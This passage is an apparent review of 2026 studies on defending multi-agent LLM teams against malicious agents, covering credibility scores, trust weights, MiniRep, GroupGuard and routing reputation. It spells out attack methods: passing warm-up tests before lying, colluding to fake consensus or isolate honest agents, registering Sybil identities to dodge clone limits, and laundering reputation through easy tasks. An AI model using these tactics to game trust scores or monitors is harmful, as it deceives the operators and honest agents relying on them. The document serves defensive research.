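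The published examples do not quite follow the printed formula. In one, the team answered wrongly, and the judge assigned contributions of 0 to two agents, 0.4 to two others and 0.2 to the fifth. Under the formula, the scores of the two agents with 0 should not have changed, but they rose by about 2%. The scores of the agents with 0.4 fell by about 2%, and the score of the agent with 0.2 stayed the same. These figures fit a rule that first subtracts an equal share (0.2 for each of five agents) from every contribution and uses an η of about 0.1. This rule moves credibility from the agents that caused a mistake to those that did not.

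At that rate, scores change slowly. An agent with a contribution of 0.4 to each wrong answer would lose half its credibility after about 35 wrong answers.

This approach can survive an adversarial majority if the judge that sets the scores is reliable, because attackers have no vote on them. For example, three attackers in a team of five start with 60% of the total credibility. If their scores fall to 0.2 each while the two honest agents rise to 0.6 each, the attackers' share drops to a third.

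Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of two honest agents and three attackers instructed to introduce subtle errors without being noticed. The agents ran on small open models, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. A coordinating model combined their answers, with or without seeing the credibility scores. When Qwen2.5 7B agents talked over randomly chosen links, the scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% on GSM8K (school mathematics) and from 17.5% to 43% on MMLU questions in mathematics and statistics. Most other combinations of model and task also improved. In one exception, Mistral 7B agents arranged in a chain did 7 points worse with the scores on open-ended research questions.

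The number of attackers also made little difference when agents were scored. With one to four attackers in a team of five, accuracy on the MMLU questions stayed near 31% with scores and never exceeded 24% without them.

However, the attackers did not always push wrong answers. On GSM8K, a simple majority vote did better than credibility scoring, even though three of the five voters were supposed to be attackers. Three attackers that agreed on a wrong answer would have outvoted the two honest agents, so the attackers must often have disagreed with each other or answered correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that attackers sometimes switched to the correct answer, perhaps persuaded by honest agents or trying to avoid suspicion.

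The quality of the judge mattered much more. When Llama 3.2 3B replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the Qwen agents' accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned contributions for only two of the five agents. GPT-4o mini judged programming tasks poorly and often rewarded code that didn't work. On 50 of these tasks, teams with credibility scores solved 12% or 16%, depending on how the agents were connected, whereas a single agent had solved 32% before any discussion.

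A stronger judge might fix this, but Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that it might then be better to give that model the task directly. Credibility scoring makes most sense when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, for example when a program can test the result. The study does not report how often honest agents lost credibility for other agents' mistakes.

### Trust from questions with known answers

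An operator can avoid depending on a judge by testing agents on questions whose answers it already knows. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) use such tests to protect a group from a single attacker that never changes its mind.

They first use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a model of opinion change from sociology, to work out how much lowering the attacker's weight should help. In this model, an agent's new belief is a weighted average of its initial belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. If the honest agents have no attachment to their initial beliefs, they all eventually adopt the attacker's opinion, no matter how little weight they give it. Down-weighting then only buys time. If they do retain some attachment, the attacker's share of the average final opinion in a group where everyone talks to everyone is

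1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / (N(1 − ψ(1 − w)))

N is the number of agents, w is the share of attention that honest agents give the attacker, and ψ is the weight they place on their peers' views compared with their own initial beliefs. In a group of six with ψ = 0.8, an attacker with an equal share of attention (w = 0.2) determines 54% of the outcome. Cutting w to 0.05 lowers this to 31%. The minimum is 17%, because the attacker's own opinion is one of the six in the average.

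The model explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the beliefs that real LLM agents reported over ten rounds, across six LLMs and two sets of tasks. The agents don't actually calculate their beliefs the way the model does.

The operator sets each agent's trust weight by giving it ten warm-up questions and squaring its accuracy. An agent that gets 80% right receives a weight of 0.64, and one that gets 50% right receives 0.25. Squaring widens the gap between good and bad agents, but no weight can exceed 1, whereas log-odds weights have no upper limit. The system puts each sender's weight next to its message in the recipient's prompt, along with instructions to rank peers by trust, add up the weights behind each answer and follow the high-trust consensus.

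Ten questions give only a rough measure of an agent's accuracy. An honest agent that is right 80% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer correct, which would give it a weight of 0.36 or less instead of 0.64. In the warm-up version, this weight stays fixed. Another version starts every agent at 0.5 and updates the weights on a random 20% of the real questions. This can correct early errors, but the operator must know the answers to those questions too.

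The attacker in these experiments had to argue persistently and persuasively for a wrong answer to questions about common sense or the choice of software tools. Abedini and colleagues measured how many honest agents switched from the correct answer to a wrong one, counting only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker. Warm-up trust reduced this attack success rate from 49% to 21% for Ministral 3 14B, from 22% to 3% for Qwen3-235B and from 19% to 2% for GPT-5 mini. Random updates without a warm-up worked equally well for GPT-5 mini but less well for the other two, and with MiniMax-M2.5 the rate rose from 10% to 16%.

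The weights measure accuracy, so an honest but weak agent also loses influence. That is reasonable when the group is choosing an answer, but a low weight is not evidence of malice. The study gives no separate figures for honest agents that received less trust than they deserved.

### Removing connections instead of lowering weights

Lowering an attacker's weight doesn't always limit its influence, because its position in the network also matters. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments without a defence, an attacker at the centre of a star-shaped network, where the other agents talk only to the centre, succeeded 65% of the time. The rate was 33% when every agent talked to every other agent and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of the star. Agents at the edge have only one neighbour, so all the attention they give to peers goes to the centre. In the model, a central attacker's influence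 therefore doesn't depend on w, and the group has to change who talks to whom to reduce it.

DynaTrust rebuilds the communication graph around suspected agents. SentinelNet uses trained detectors to rank each agent's neighbours and removes the lowest-ranked ones. A bio-autonomic framework presented at AAAI 2026 combines gossip with anomaly detection.

Such measures make false alarms more harmful, since a wrongly removed agent can no longer contribute. A rule that always removes the lowest-ranked neighbour will remove an honest one when there are no attackers. SAC avoids this by dropping only answers that score below the agent's own. Anomaly detection can wrongly flag an honest specialist that behaves unlike the rest of the group.

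### Whether the attackers knew the scoring rule

The table compares the four systems with detailed results. The percentages come from different tasks and models, so they don't show which system is best.

| System | Who or what supplies the evidence | Attackers | Result without the defence | Result with it | Attackers tried to game the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, MATH | The receiving agent | 1 of 7 | 47–50% correct (with CP-WBFT instead) | 73–75% correct | No |
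| RAPS, MMLU | A watchdog in each agent | 3 of 5 | 33% correct | 83% correct | No |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 on GSM8K | An outside judge | 3 of 5 | 65% correct | 75.5% correct | No |
| Abedini and colleagues, Qwen3-235B | Known answers | 1 per group | 22% attack success | 3% attack success | In a separate test |

The "no" entries are the main limit of this evidence. In RAPS, the attackers were told only to lie, and SAC's attacker replayed stored answers. The attackers in credibility scoring tried to hide their errors from the other agents, but had no instructions for raising their own scores. Real attackers could study the scoring rule and adapt to it.

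Abedini and colleagues tested a simple on-off attack. Their adaptive attacker knew which questions belonged to the warm-up, answered those correctly and then began to lie. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the three network layouts and both sets of tasks.

| Model | No defence | Warm-up trust, ordinary attacker | Warm-up trust, adaptive attacker | Warm-up trust plus random updates, adaptive attacker |
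|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Against the adaptive attacker, warm-up trust was worse than no defence for every model. GPT-OSS-120B had been the hardest to mislead, but it became the easiest once the system marked the attacker as trustworthy.

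The attacker's 95% success rate suggests that many agents deferred to the single peer with the highest weight instead of adding up the weights as instructed. Suppose that, in a fully connected group of six, the honest agents each scored 80% in the warm-up and the attacker scored 100%. An honest agent would hear from four honest peers with a combined weight of 2.56 and from the attacker with a weight of 1. If those four peers all gave the correct answer, the weighted vote would favour it. Calculating the vote in ordinary code would prevent agents from simply following the highest-weighted peer, although the attacker would still have more influence than it deserved.

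Adding random updates after the warm-up lowered the success rate for all five models. It fell below the level with no defence for Ministral and Qwen3 but stayed above it for the other three. Abedini and colleagues describe an attacker that knows the warm-up questions as the worst case, since a real system would not reveal them. An attacker that can't identify them could answer everything correctly until it has a reason to lie. They also mention attackers that want to influence only particular decisions that the warm-up questions don't cover. Such an attacker would have no reason to answer those questions incorrectly.

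## Experiments in which malicious agents build up reputation or vote together

Most attackers in the experiments described so far lied without trying to raise their own scores. Two studies from 2026 test more capable attackers. In *MiniRep*, by a team at Tsinghua University, attackers earn a good record before they lie, or agree on a wrong answer in advance. In *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), attackers support each other in discussion and try to get honest agents ignored.

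### Seven ways to attack a group that keeps scores

The Tsinghua team took five of its seven attacks from research on reputation systems and the other two from mutation testing, in which software engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether their tests catch them.

| Attack | What the malicious agents do |
|---|---|
| Random coordinated | All submit the same wrong answer, chosen at random |
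| Optimized coordinated | Search for the wrong answer most likely to change the group's result |
| Diverse collusion | Submit different arguments for the same wrong conclusion |
| On-off | Answer honestly at first, then attack on every question |
| Adaptive | Answer honestly at first, then let only some members attack at a time |
| Arithmetic change | Alter one operation in an otherwise honest answer |
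| Boundary change | Alter one limit or constant, such as "less than" to "at most" |

The on-off and adaptive attacks exploit a weakness of any score built only on history. Beta Reputation, one of the older methods in the comparison, keeps counts like those in RAPS but has no forgetting factor. Each answer earns a rating between 0 and 1. If an attacker earns a rating of 1 on each of 30 questions while honest agents average 0.8, its score is 0.97 and theirs is 0.78. If it then answers every question wrongly and gets a rating of 0 each time, it still outranks them until its eighth wrong answer.

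*MiniRep* illustrates the danger with a question about the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents correctly answer (3, −1), and three attackers answer (3, 1). If the attackers' records give them more combined weight than the honest agents, the group answers (3, 1).

### Checking the current answer

MiniRep therefore adjusts each agent's historical weight before it counts the votes. Its first module rates the quality of every answer from two sources. One is public support, which mostly measures how far other agents agree, counting each underlying model once. The other is a verifier, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters that the researchers trained to estimate whether an answer is correct. For an answer in the right format,

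quality = 0.25 × public support + 0.75 × verifier's estimate

If public support is at least 0.8 and the verifier's estimate is lower, the verifier's share drops from 0.75 to 0.64, so that it can't easily overrule a broad consensus.

The same module estimates the risk that an answer is an attack:

risk = 0.55 × behaviour score + 0.30 × (1 − verifier's estimate) + 0.10 × manipulation signals

A small neural network computes the behaviour score from signs such as disagreement with the group or unusual answer length. Manipulation signals are phrases in which an agent tries to override instructions or falsely claims that everyone agrees. MiniRep flags an agent whose answer looks wrong only if its behaviour score is also high, and it flags at most three of ten agents per question.

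The second module, which combines the answers, turns these ratings into a new weight:

weight = historical weight × e^(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × penalty)

The penalty for an unflagged answer is a quarter of its risk or half of the agent's record of past suspicion, whichever is larger. The penalty for a flagged answer is at least 0.9, and MiniRep also divides the weight by 100.

As an example, suppose that on the circle question each attacker has a historical weight of 1 and each honest agent has 0.4. The honest answers have the median quality of 0.7 and a risk of 0.1. No agent has a record of suspicion, and the example leaves out the limit on agents that share a model, described below.

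| Case | Weight of three attackers | Weight of seven honest agents | Group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| History alone | 3.00 | 2.80 | Wrong |
| Attackers rated 0.3 for quality and 0.4 for risk, no flag | 0.41 | 2.29 | Correct |
| Same ratings, all three flagged | Below 0.01 | 2.29 | Correct |
| Attackers rated the same as honest agents | 2.46 | 2.29 | Wrong |

MiniRep can defeat an attack without identifying the attackers, as long as their answers look worse to the verifier than the other agents' answers. If the attackers fool the verifier, their good records count in full.

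### Agents that share a model

The second module also limits the combined influence of a clone group, which is a set of agents running on the same underlying model. If a group has m members, its total weight can't exceed

largest member's weight × (1 + 0.15 × (√m − 1))

Three equal clones therefore count as 1.11 agents, ten count as 1.32, and a thousand would count as 5.6. MiniRep then selects seven of the ten agents to vote, where possible using at least three models and no more than three agents from any one model.

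### Cooldown and recovery

After the group answers a question, the third module updates each agent's record and puts any flagged agent on a cooldown of at least three questions. During the cooldown, MiniRep divides the agent's weight by 50 and lets it vote only if there aren't enough unrestricted agents.

To recover, the agent has to give three unflagged answers in a row with a quality no more than 0.05 below the median. Each further answer that meets this standard shrinks its record of suspicion. Submitting nothing usable leaves the record unchanged, so an attacker can't recover by waiting. Many designs lack an explicit readmission rule like this, but recovery under it is slow. By the published formulas, an agent that gets one flag and then behaves perfectly would still have its weight cut to about a fifth on the fourth question afterwards, before MiniRep also lowers its historical weight.

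The detector also flags honest agents. On mathematics questions, it caught about 35% of malicious answers and flagged about 9% of the rest. If those false alarms were spread randomly, an honest agent would spend about a quarter of its time on cooldown. They probably fall mostly on weak agents, whose honest answers are more often wrong.

### Results on three datasets

The researchers used 100 questions from each of three datasets: MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval Pro (Python programming) and GoEmotions (labelling the emotions in short comments). Ten agents, drawn from seven commercial models, answered each question, and three of the ten were malicious. The group was all strong models, seven strong and three weak, all weak, or a random mix. The attackers ran on the stronger models, the weaker ones, or one of two random selections. The four mixes, four attacker placements and seven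 attacks gave 4 × 4 × 7 = 112 attack conditions per dataset.

All eight methods processed the same stored answers. The table compares five of the methods. TrueSkill, a rating system from online games, ranks the agents after each question.

| Method | MATH, no attack | MATH, attacked | Programming, no attack | Programming, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 59.25% | 43.75% | 79.50% | 51.75% |
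| EigenTrust | 56.00% | 42.01% | 76.50% | 77.92% |
| Beta Reputation | 55.25% | 54.37% | 76.75% | 73.87% |
| TrueSkill | 51.75% | 48.56% | 77.50% | 71.01% |
| MiniRep | 66.75% | 61.95% | 77.75% | 78.15% |

MiniRep beat every other method in 84 of the 112 attack conditions on MATH, including all 28 with seven strong agents and three weak ones. With only weak agents, its average was slightly lower than Beta Reputation's (35.7% against 36.0%). On programming, it led EigenTrust by only 0.23 points under attack. On GoEmotions, it matched the full set of correct labels most often under attack, but Beta Reputation did better on a measure that gives credit for partly correct sets. Equal voting did better than MiniRep on that measure and on programming when nobody attacked.

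The MATH result shows that looking at the current answer helps, but it shows less clearly that MiniRep resists attackers. MiniRep already led Beta Reputation by 11.5 points without attackers, and the attacks narrowed that lead to 7.6 points. MiniRep also let at least one malicious answer reach the vote on 51% of attacked questions, compared with 31% for Beta Reputation. But when one did, it matched the group's final answer only 26% of the time, compared with 41% for Beta Reputation.

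A vote weighted by the verifier's estimate alone, with no reputation, might do as well as MiniRep, since MiniRep used the verifier's ratings before choosing each answer, while the older methods received them only after each question. The researchers did not test such a vote. They also did not remove MiniRep's parts one at a time, so it isn't clear how much the cooldown or the clone limit contributes.

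The design also suited a group with exactly three attackers. MiniRep can flag at most three agents, and most methods choose seven voters out of ten. If five agents attacked at once, at least two would go unflagged. Although the paper is about debate, the agents never read each other's answers in these tests, so the attackers could not persuade anyone.

### How the older scores fared under each attack

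*MiniRep* reports separate averages only for the arithmetic and boundary changes. For four other attacks it gives selected cases, and it includes the random coordinated attack only in a larger average. The rows below come from different datasets, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Attack | Test | Equal votes | EigenTrust | Beta | TrueSkill | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
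| Optimized coordinated | GoEmotions, one case, partial credit | 18.6 | 21.9 | 35.8 | 35.3 | 33.0 |
| Diverse collusion | MATH, one case | 53.0 | 47.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 73.0 |
| On-off | Programming, mean of four cases | 46.0 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 62.5 | 81.5 |
| Adaptive | Programming, mean of four cases | 80.0 | 80.3 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| Arithmetic change | MATH, mean of 16 | 39.9 | 38.8 | 53.7 | 47.4 | 61.0 |
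| Boundary change | MATH, mean of 16 | 37.2 | 36.8 | 54.3 | 47.4 | 62.4 |

The on-off attack hurt TrueSkill most among the three older scores. TrueSkill's accuracy fell to 51–64% in three of the four cases but stayed at 79% when the attackers ran on weak models. TrueSkill converts ratings into weights exponentially, so a strong agent that builds an early lead keeps a large weight after it turns malicious. The adaptive attack did little damage to any method, including equal voting, so it is weak evidence of which one is safer.

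EigenTrust did well on programming but no better than equal votes on MATH, where it let malicious answers into the vote about as often as random selection did (95% of attacked questions for both). A likely reason is how the researchers adapted it. Their agents did not rate each other, so every agent's trust came from the same verifier ratings, with bad ratings subtracted from good ones. If every agent's ratings average below one half, all the totals are zero and every agent gets the same weight. The original method, in which peers rate each other and a few members are pre-trusted, might behave differently.

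Equal voting probably did badly on programming because honest agents rarely write identical code. The final step rewards programs with the same structure, so three copies of a malicious program can have more support than seven correct programs that all differ.

The researchers trained the verifier without the arithmetic and boundary changes, and MiniRep still scored 61.0% and 62.4% against them, which is some evidence that it can handle unfamiliar attacks. However, these attackers did not know how the verifier worked and could not test their answers against it in advance.

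### When the system doesn't know who shares a model

The clone limit needs a correct list of which model each agent runs on, which the experiments supplied. *MiniRep* argues that an agent registry could provide this list. That is reasonable when an operator runs the team, but in an open market someone would have to check whether owners correctly declare which model each agent uses.

If three attackers run on one model but register under three different model names, their combined limit rises from 1.11 to 3 times the weight of one agent. More generally, in a simulation, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) finds that methods which treat reports as independent quickly get worse as more reports repeat the same underlying evidence. The simulation assumes a simple statistical model of the reports and does not use real LLM agents.

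Attackers can get around the limit without lying about their models by using different ones. If seven honest agents share a popular model and three attackers each use a different one, the limit gives the honest agents little more combined weight than a single agent. The attackers would then hold more than 70% of the weight if all the agents had equally good records and equally convincing answers. The limit stops one model's errors from dominating, but it doesn't account for how many owners control the agents.

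MiniRep also assumes that each agent keeps the same identity. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, points out that giving newcomers tiny weights doesn't remove the Sybil problem. A thousand newcomers with a weight of 0.01 each would outvote nine full members. MiniRep's limit would contain them only if the system detected that they belonged together.

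Model labels can affect the discussion itself. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes agents that received false labels and then backed peers with the same label. In another example, an agent with the correct answer voted for a peer with a wrong one, citing their shared model family. The group then elected that peer and adopted its answer. A limit on the final vote comes too late to undo that kind of influence.

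### Collusion in conversation

Tao and colleagues let their agents talk, so their attackers could work by persuasion. They tested three tactics:

- **False consensus:** the attackers endorse each other's arguments so that a wrong answer seems to have independent support.
- **Targeted suppression:** they keep questioning one honest agent, whether or not it is right, until the others discount what it says.
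- **Group exclusion:** they trust only each other and reject everything the rest of the group proposes.

Targeted suppression and group exclusion aim to isolate honest agents. They are the conversational form of bad-mouthing, and could be more harmful in a group that acts on complaints. Suppose a team of five removes any member that two others accuse. Two attackers can accuse one honest agent and then another, raising their share of the team from 40% to 50% and then to 67%. The honest agents lose their majority even though no new attacker has joined.

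In the experiments, the attackers could only talk, and the teams had no rule for expelling a member that others complained about. Two of the five agents in each team were malicious and had up to three rounds to get the team to choose a wrong answer. The table shows how often they succeeded, averaged over five datasets covering school mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The second column gives the success rate for the better of two attacks in which the same number of attackers worked independently.

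| Model | Independent attackers | False consensus | Targeted suppression | Group exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.6% | 46.4% | 42.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8% | 52.0% | 50.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4% | 53.6% | 47.8% | 54.4% |

In Tao and colleagues' tests, which had two attackers in teams of five, coordination added between 0.4 and 19.2 points. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retested their tactics with the same numbers of attackers and agents but different models, datasets and connections between agents, and found a much smaller effect. Independent attackers succeeded 61.4% of the time on average, and attackers using Tao and colleagues' tactics 64.2%. In three of nine combinations of model and dataset, the coordinated attackers did slightly worse than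 the independent ones. Luo and colleagues' own version, in which attackers read their allies' latest messages and decide whether to endorse them or add a new argument, reached 67.2%. Collusion seems to help attackers, but how much depends heavily on the setup.

### Detecting the colluders

Tao and colleagues' proposed defence, GroupGuard, starts with an LLM auditor that labels each message as support, questioning or neutral information. GroupGuard uses these labels to build a graph of which agents support or challenge which others, and searches for clusters of agents that support each other.

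For false consensus, a cluster's suspicion score is the average of its loyalty (how strongly members support each other) and its aggression (how strongly they challenge outsiders). For group exclusion, the score uses the share of outsiders that the cluster challenges instead of aggression. Suppose A and B support each other once, and each challenges C once but doesn't challenge D or E. Their loyalty is 1 and their aggression is 2/6, because they made two of six possible challenges, so their false-consensus score is 0.67. Two honest agents that agree with each other and both correct C's mistake would get the same score.

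To detect targeted suppression, the auditor looks for an agent whose share of supportive messages drops sharply and that receives far more challenges than average, most of them from a few sources. It then suspects those sources. A burst of accusations therefore counts as evidence against the accusers rather than the accused. This could protect an honest target, but it could also incriminate honest agents that have caught a real attacker.

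The published thresholds are hard to reconcile with the main experiments. The number of challenges a victim receives must exceed the mean by two standard deviations, but in a group of five no member can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, even if it receives every challenge. Other parts of the system, or details missing from the description, must account for some of the reported success.

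Suspected agents next face a honeypot, a test meant to expose attackers. They answer multiple-choice questions about workplace conflicts, with options that range from accepting criticism to organising allies against the critic. GroupGuard chooses the questions that best separate known attackers from honest agents in a simulation. This step raised detection accuracy for false consensus from 63.4% to 83.2% in one comparison. But the attackers did not know about the test, and an attacker that did know could pick the harmless option. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may learn to imitate honest behaviour.

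If an agent fails, GroupGuard cuts all its outgoing connections, so the agent can still read messages but can't send any. The design has no way to readmit it.

### False alarms

GroupGuard's average detection accuracy ranged from 71.2% to 88.0%, depending on the model and tactic. G-Safeguard, an earlier detector that has to be trained on labelled examples, scored within 2.4 points of GroupGuard in every case and higher in one. After GroupGuard removed the agents it identified, DeepSeek-V3.1 teams facing false consensus recovered to 94.2% task accuracy. Tao and colleagues also report good results for teams of 10 and 20, but the three accuracy figures for teams of 20 are identical to the detection rates for DeepSeek-V3.1 teams of five, which may be a copying error.

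GroupGuard also removed honest agents. Precision, the share of accused agents that really were attackers, was between 78% and 83% for false consensus, so about one accused agent in five was innocent. For targeted suppression in programming, it was 71%. In teams with two attackers and three honest agents, the false-consensus figures for general knowledge imply that each honest agent had about a 16% chance of removal per question. That is roughly one honest agent removed for every two questions, a high rate for a permanent penalty. Tao and colleagues nevertheless consider precision high enough that GroupGuard would not often mistake honest agents for attackers. The published tables give no false-alarm rate for teams without attackers.

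Wrongful removals also reduce the margin that voting rules depend on. If a detector removes one honest agent from a group of ten and misses all three attackers, three of the remaining nine agents are attackers, and the group no longer meets the requirement that fewer than one third be malicious.

Correcting a suspected agent's messages does less harm than excluding the agent when the suspicion is wrong. Luo and colleagues' defence, STAR, has an LLM check each sentence and attach a correction to any claim it judges false. It also excludes the agents that made such claims from the final vote. Against their coordinated attack, teams without a defence answered 30% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 42% with exclusion alone, 63% with correction alone, and 70% with both. Most of the benefit therefore came from correction, which lets a suspected agent keep contributing. Like MiniRep, STAR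 depends on a model that can recognise false claims. Luo and colleagues report how many attackers it caught but not how many honest agents it excluded.

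## Experiments that game the scores used to hand out tasks

Reputation can also decide who gets work. In many designs, a router (a program that assigns tasks) sends each task to the agent with the best score. An attacker with a slightly inflated score can then receive every task of a given kind, whereas one with an inflated vote still has to outweigh the other voters. One recent study tests an attack on such a score, and two others propose ranking systems and test them against groups of false identities.

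### Borrowing evidence from related skills

An agent may be good at one job and poor at another, so a router can do better with a separate score for each skill. But most agents will have only a short record in most skills. Xia and Wang study a common remedy, which is to borrow evidence from related skills. With one related skill, an agent's score for the skill that a task requires (the target skill) is

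score = (n × s + β × m × e) / (n + β × m)

Here n is the number of target-skill tasks in the agent's record and s is its average result on them, from 0 to 1. The related skill has m tasks with an average result of e. The borrowing strength β is 0.1 in the main tests, so ten related tasks count as much as one direct task. Each further related skill adds a term of the same form.

Suppose an agent failed its only phone task but averages 0.9 over 20 note-taking tasks. Without borrowing, its phone score is 0. With borrowing, it is (0 + 1.8) / (1 + 2), or 0.6, which is probably a fairer estimate.

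Xia and Wang measure routing regret, the gap in true ability between the best available agent and the one the router chose. In a simulation with specialised agents and one recorded task for each agent in each skill, borrowing reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107. The advantage disappeared as the agents' records grew longer.

### Why one easy success is enough

An attacker that has never tried the target skill has n = 0, so the formula becomes

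score = (β × m × e) / (β × m) = e

Because β and m cancel, a single perfect note-taking task gives the attacker a phone score of 1, however weak the borrowing is. An honest agent that averages 0.8 over 24 phone tasks and 0.9 over 24 note-taking tasks scores only 0.81, so the router sends phone tasks to the attacker.

Xia and Wang call this reputation laundering. The attacker doesn't need to lie, because it really did complete the note-taking task and a program checked the result. Signed or independently verified records would only confirm that success. The mistake is treating one success in an easy skill as strong evidence of ability in a harder one.

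An honest newcomer with one note-taking success would also outrank experienced phone agents, because the score doesn't reflect how little evidence it is based on.

### The attack on 14 agents

To see whether this matters outside a simulation, Xia and Wang used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. The results cover 14 agents, which combine four ways of organising an agent's work with four models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA3-70B. Each agent attempted the same 168 tasks across seven apps.

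The best agent varied by app. A router that always used the best overall agent would have averaged 0.743, while one that used the best agent for each app would have averaged 0.784. Separate scores for each app would therefore have added only about 0.04, and only 0.01 on a harder set of 380 tasks.

The attack used note-taking as the easy skill and phone tasks as the target. Agents that did well at one usually did well at the other (a correlation of 0.86), so using results on one to predict the other looked justified. Xia and Wang added an attacker with perfect note-taking results, no record on phone tasks and no ability to do them. Regret rose from 0 to 0.94. The formula printed in their paper averages regret over all seven skills, so capturing one skill could add at most 0.14. The 0.94 therefore appears to cover phone tasks alone.

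One easy task had the same effect as 24. Splitting 24 tasks among as many as six identities also worked, as did returning under a new name with eight easy tasks. The only attacker that failed had a real record of poor phone results, which lowered its score.

The attack also distorted a test that operators could use to decide whether separate scores are worthwhile. The true advantage of separate scores for these two skills was 0.19, but the test gave −0.06 when the attacker's perfect results entered the overall ranking. An operator who relied on that result would stop using separate scores.

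Xia and Wang added the attacker's record to a table of existing results and recalculated the scores, without running any agents. This is good evidence about the formula, and the age of the models matters little. It doesn't show how often real routers use such a formula or how quickly an operator would notice the failed phone tasks.

### Defences against laundering

Only one of the defences that Xia and Wang examined stopped the attack.

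| Defence | What happened |
|---|---|
| Limit how many easy tasks an agent can accumulate | Failed, because one is enough |
| Reduce or cap borrowing | Failed, because β cancels |
| Borrow in proportion to the measured correlation between skills | Failed, because the two skills really are correlated |
| Flag agents with a perfect easy record and no target record | Identified the attacker but didn't change the routing |
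| Borrow only for agents with at least one direct result (the zero-evidence gate) | Brought regret back to 0 |

The third defence, adaptive coupling, was the safest choice in the simulations without attackers. It prevents honest errors by stopping borrowing between unrelated skills, but an attacker can get around it by choosing two related skills.

The flag had no false alarms, but the test could hardly have produced any, because every honest agent had attempted all 168 tasks and so had a phone record. The gate didn't disadvantage honest agents in this test for the same reason. In an open market, many honest newcomers would match the pattern that the flag looks for. Under the gate, a newcomer with no direct record would have no usable score, so the router would have to reserve some tasks for untested agents.

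An attacker can get past the gate by attempting one phone task. If the attempt fails, the attacker has to make up for it with easy successes, and Xia and Wang found that this took 64. Sixty-four were not enough to offset two, four or eight failures, though by the formula twice as many easy successes would offset twice as many failures.

These figures assume that the attacker fails its one phone task. If it succeeds, every result in its record is perfect and its score is 1 again. Even a weak agent may manage one simple task, so the figure of 64 overstates the gate's protection. Requiring ten direct results would be safer but would remove most of the benefit of borrowing, which is greatest for agents with short records.

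A designer could instead start every agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure in each skill, much as RAPS does with its starting counts, but Xia and Wang did not test this. The attacker with one note-taking success would then score 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, against 0.79 for the honest agent in the earlier example. A lucky phone success would raise the attacker's score to only 0.68. Without that phone success, the attacker would need 28 easy successes to take the lead, so limits on easy tasks would start to work.

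*TrustFlow* (2026) also keeps a reputation for each topic and restricts how trust passes between topics. It reports that four kinds of attack lowered the accuracy of its top five recommendations by at most 4 percentage points. That average can hide a successful attack on one topic. If one of the top five results were a bad agent in one search out of five, accuracy would fall by 4 points, and a router that always took the first result might pick the bad agent in all of those searches.

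### AgentRank-UC and agents that call each other

Xia and Wang base their scores on results that a program has checked. For work such as writing or translation, a ranking usually has to rely on customers' reports, and the customers may be working with the seller. *SYLVA* (2026), a design for agent markets, lists attacks it has to stop, including rings of accounts that repeatedly hire each other and leave five-star ratings.

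Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking called AgentRank-UC for markets where agents call on each other for work. Each calling agent regularly submits a summary of how many calls it made to each agent, how many succeeded, and their quality, speed, cost and risk. The market operator computes two scores from these summaries. The usage score measures how much other agents rely on an agent, and the competence score gives more weight to calls that went well. Both spread through the network in the same way as trust in EigenTrust, and a fixed share goes directly to all agents so that newcomers are visible. The final score is proportional to

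usage^p × competence^(1 − p)

where p, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of usage. Multiplying the scores penalises agents that are popular but poor. With p = 0.5, a group with 16% of all usage and 8% of all competence ends up with about 11% of the combined score.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested the ranking in a simulated market without LLMs. Each agent had a fixed probability of success for each type of task. A clique of 5 to 10 Sybil identities, which succeeded about half the time, preferentially called each other. The table shows the clique's share of the total score after 36 rounds.

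| Task type | Usage only | Usage and competence | Competence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Second | 16% | 12% | 9% |
| Third | 17% | 12% | 8% |

If this simulation had 100 agents, like the others in the paper, an equal division would give the clique 5–10%. Usage alone gave it clearly more, and adding competence removed part of the excess. But competence alone did better still for all three task types, so the experiment provides no reason to include usage as a defence against Sybil identities. Krishanamachari and Rajesh include it because competence alone may undervalue capable agents that few others know.

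The simulated clique also made no false reports. Its members called each other often, but the success of each call depended on their true ability. Real colluders would report that every call succeeded.

Colluding agents may not even need to exaggerate each other's results. As in EigenTrust, each caller's shares add up to 1, so an agent that calls only its accomplices gives them its whole competence vote, even if it reports mediocre results. Dividing by the caller's total cancels the level of success, much as β cancels in Xia and Wang's formula. Suppose there are 100 agents, ten of them in a clique, and 15% of the total competence score is divided equally among all agents while 85% is distributed according to callers' reports. Honest agents give the clique 5% of their competence votes. If clique members do the same, the clique gets about 6% of the total score. If they call only each other,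 it gets 30%.

The paper proves a limit on what a clique can gain by making extra calls, but the proof assumes that collusion leaves competence scores unchanged. Under the published formulas, a clique can change those scores just by choosing whom it calls.

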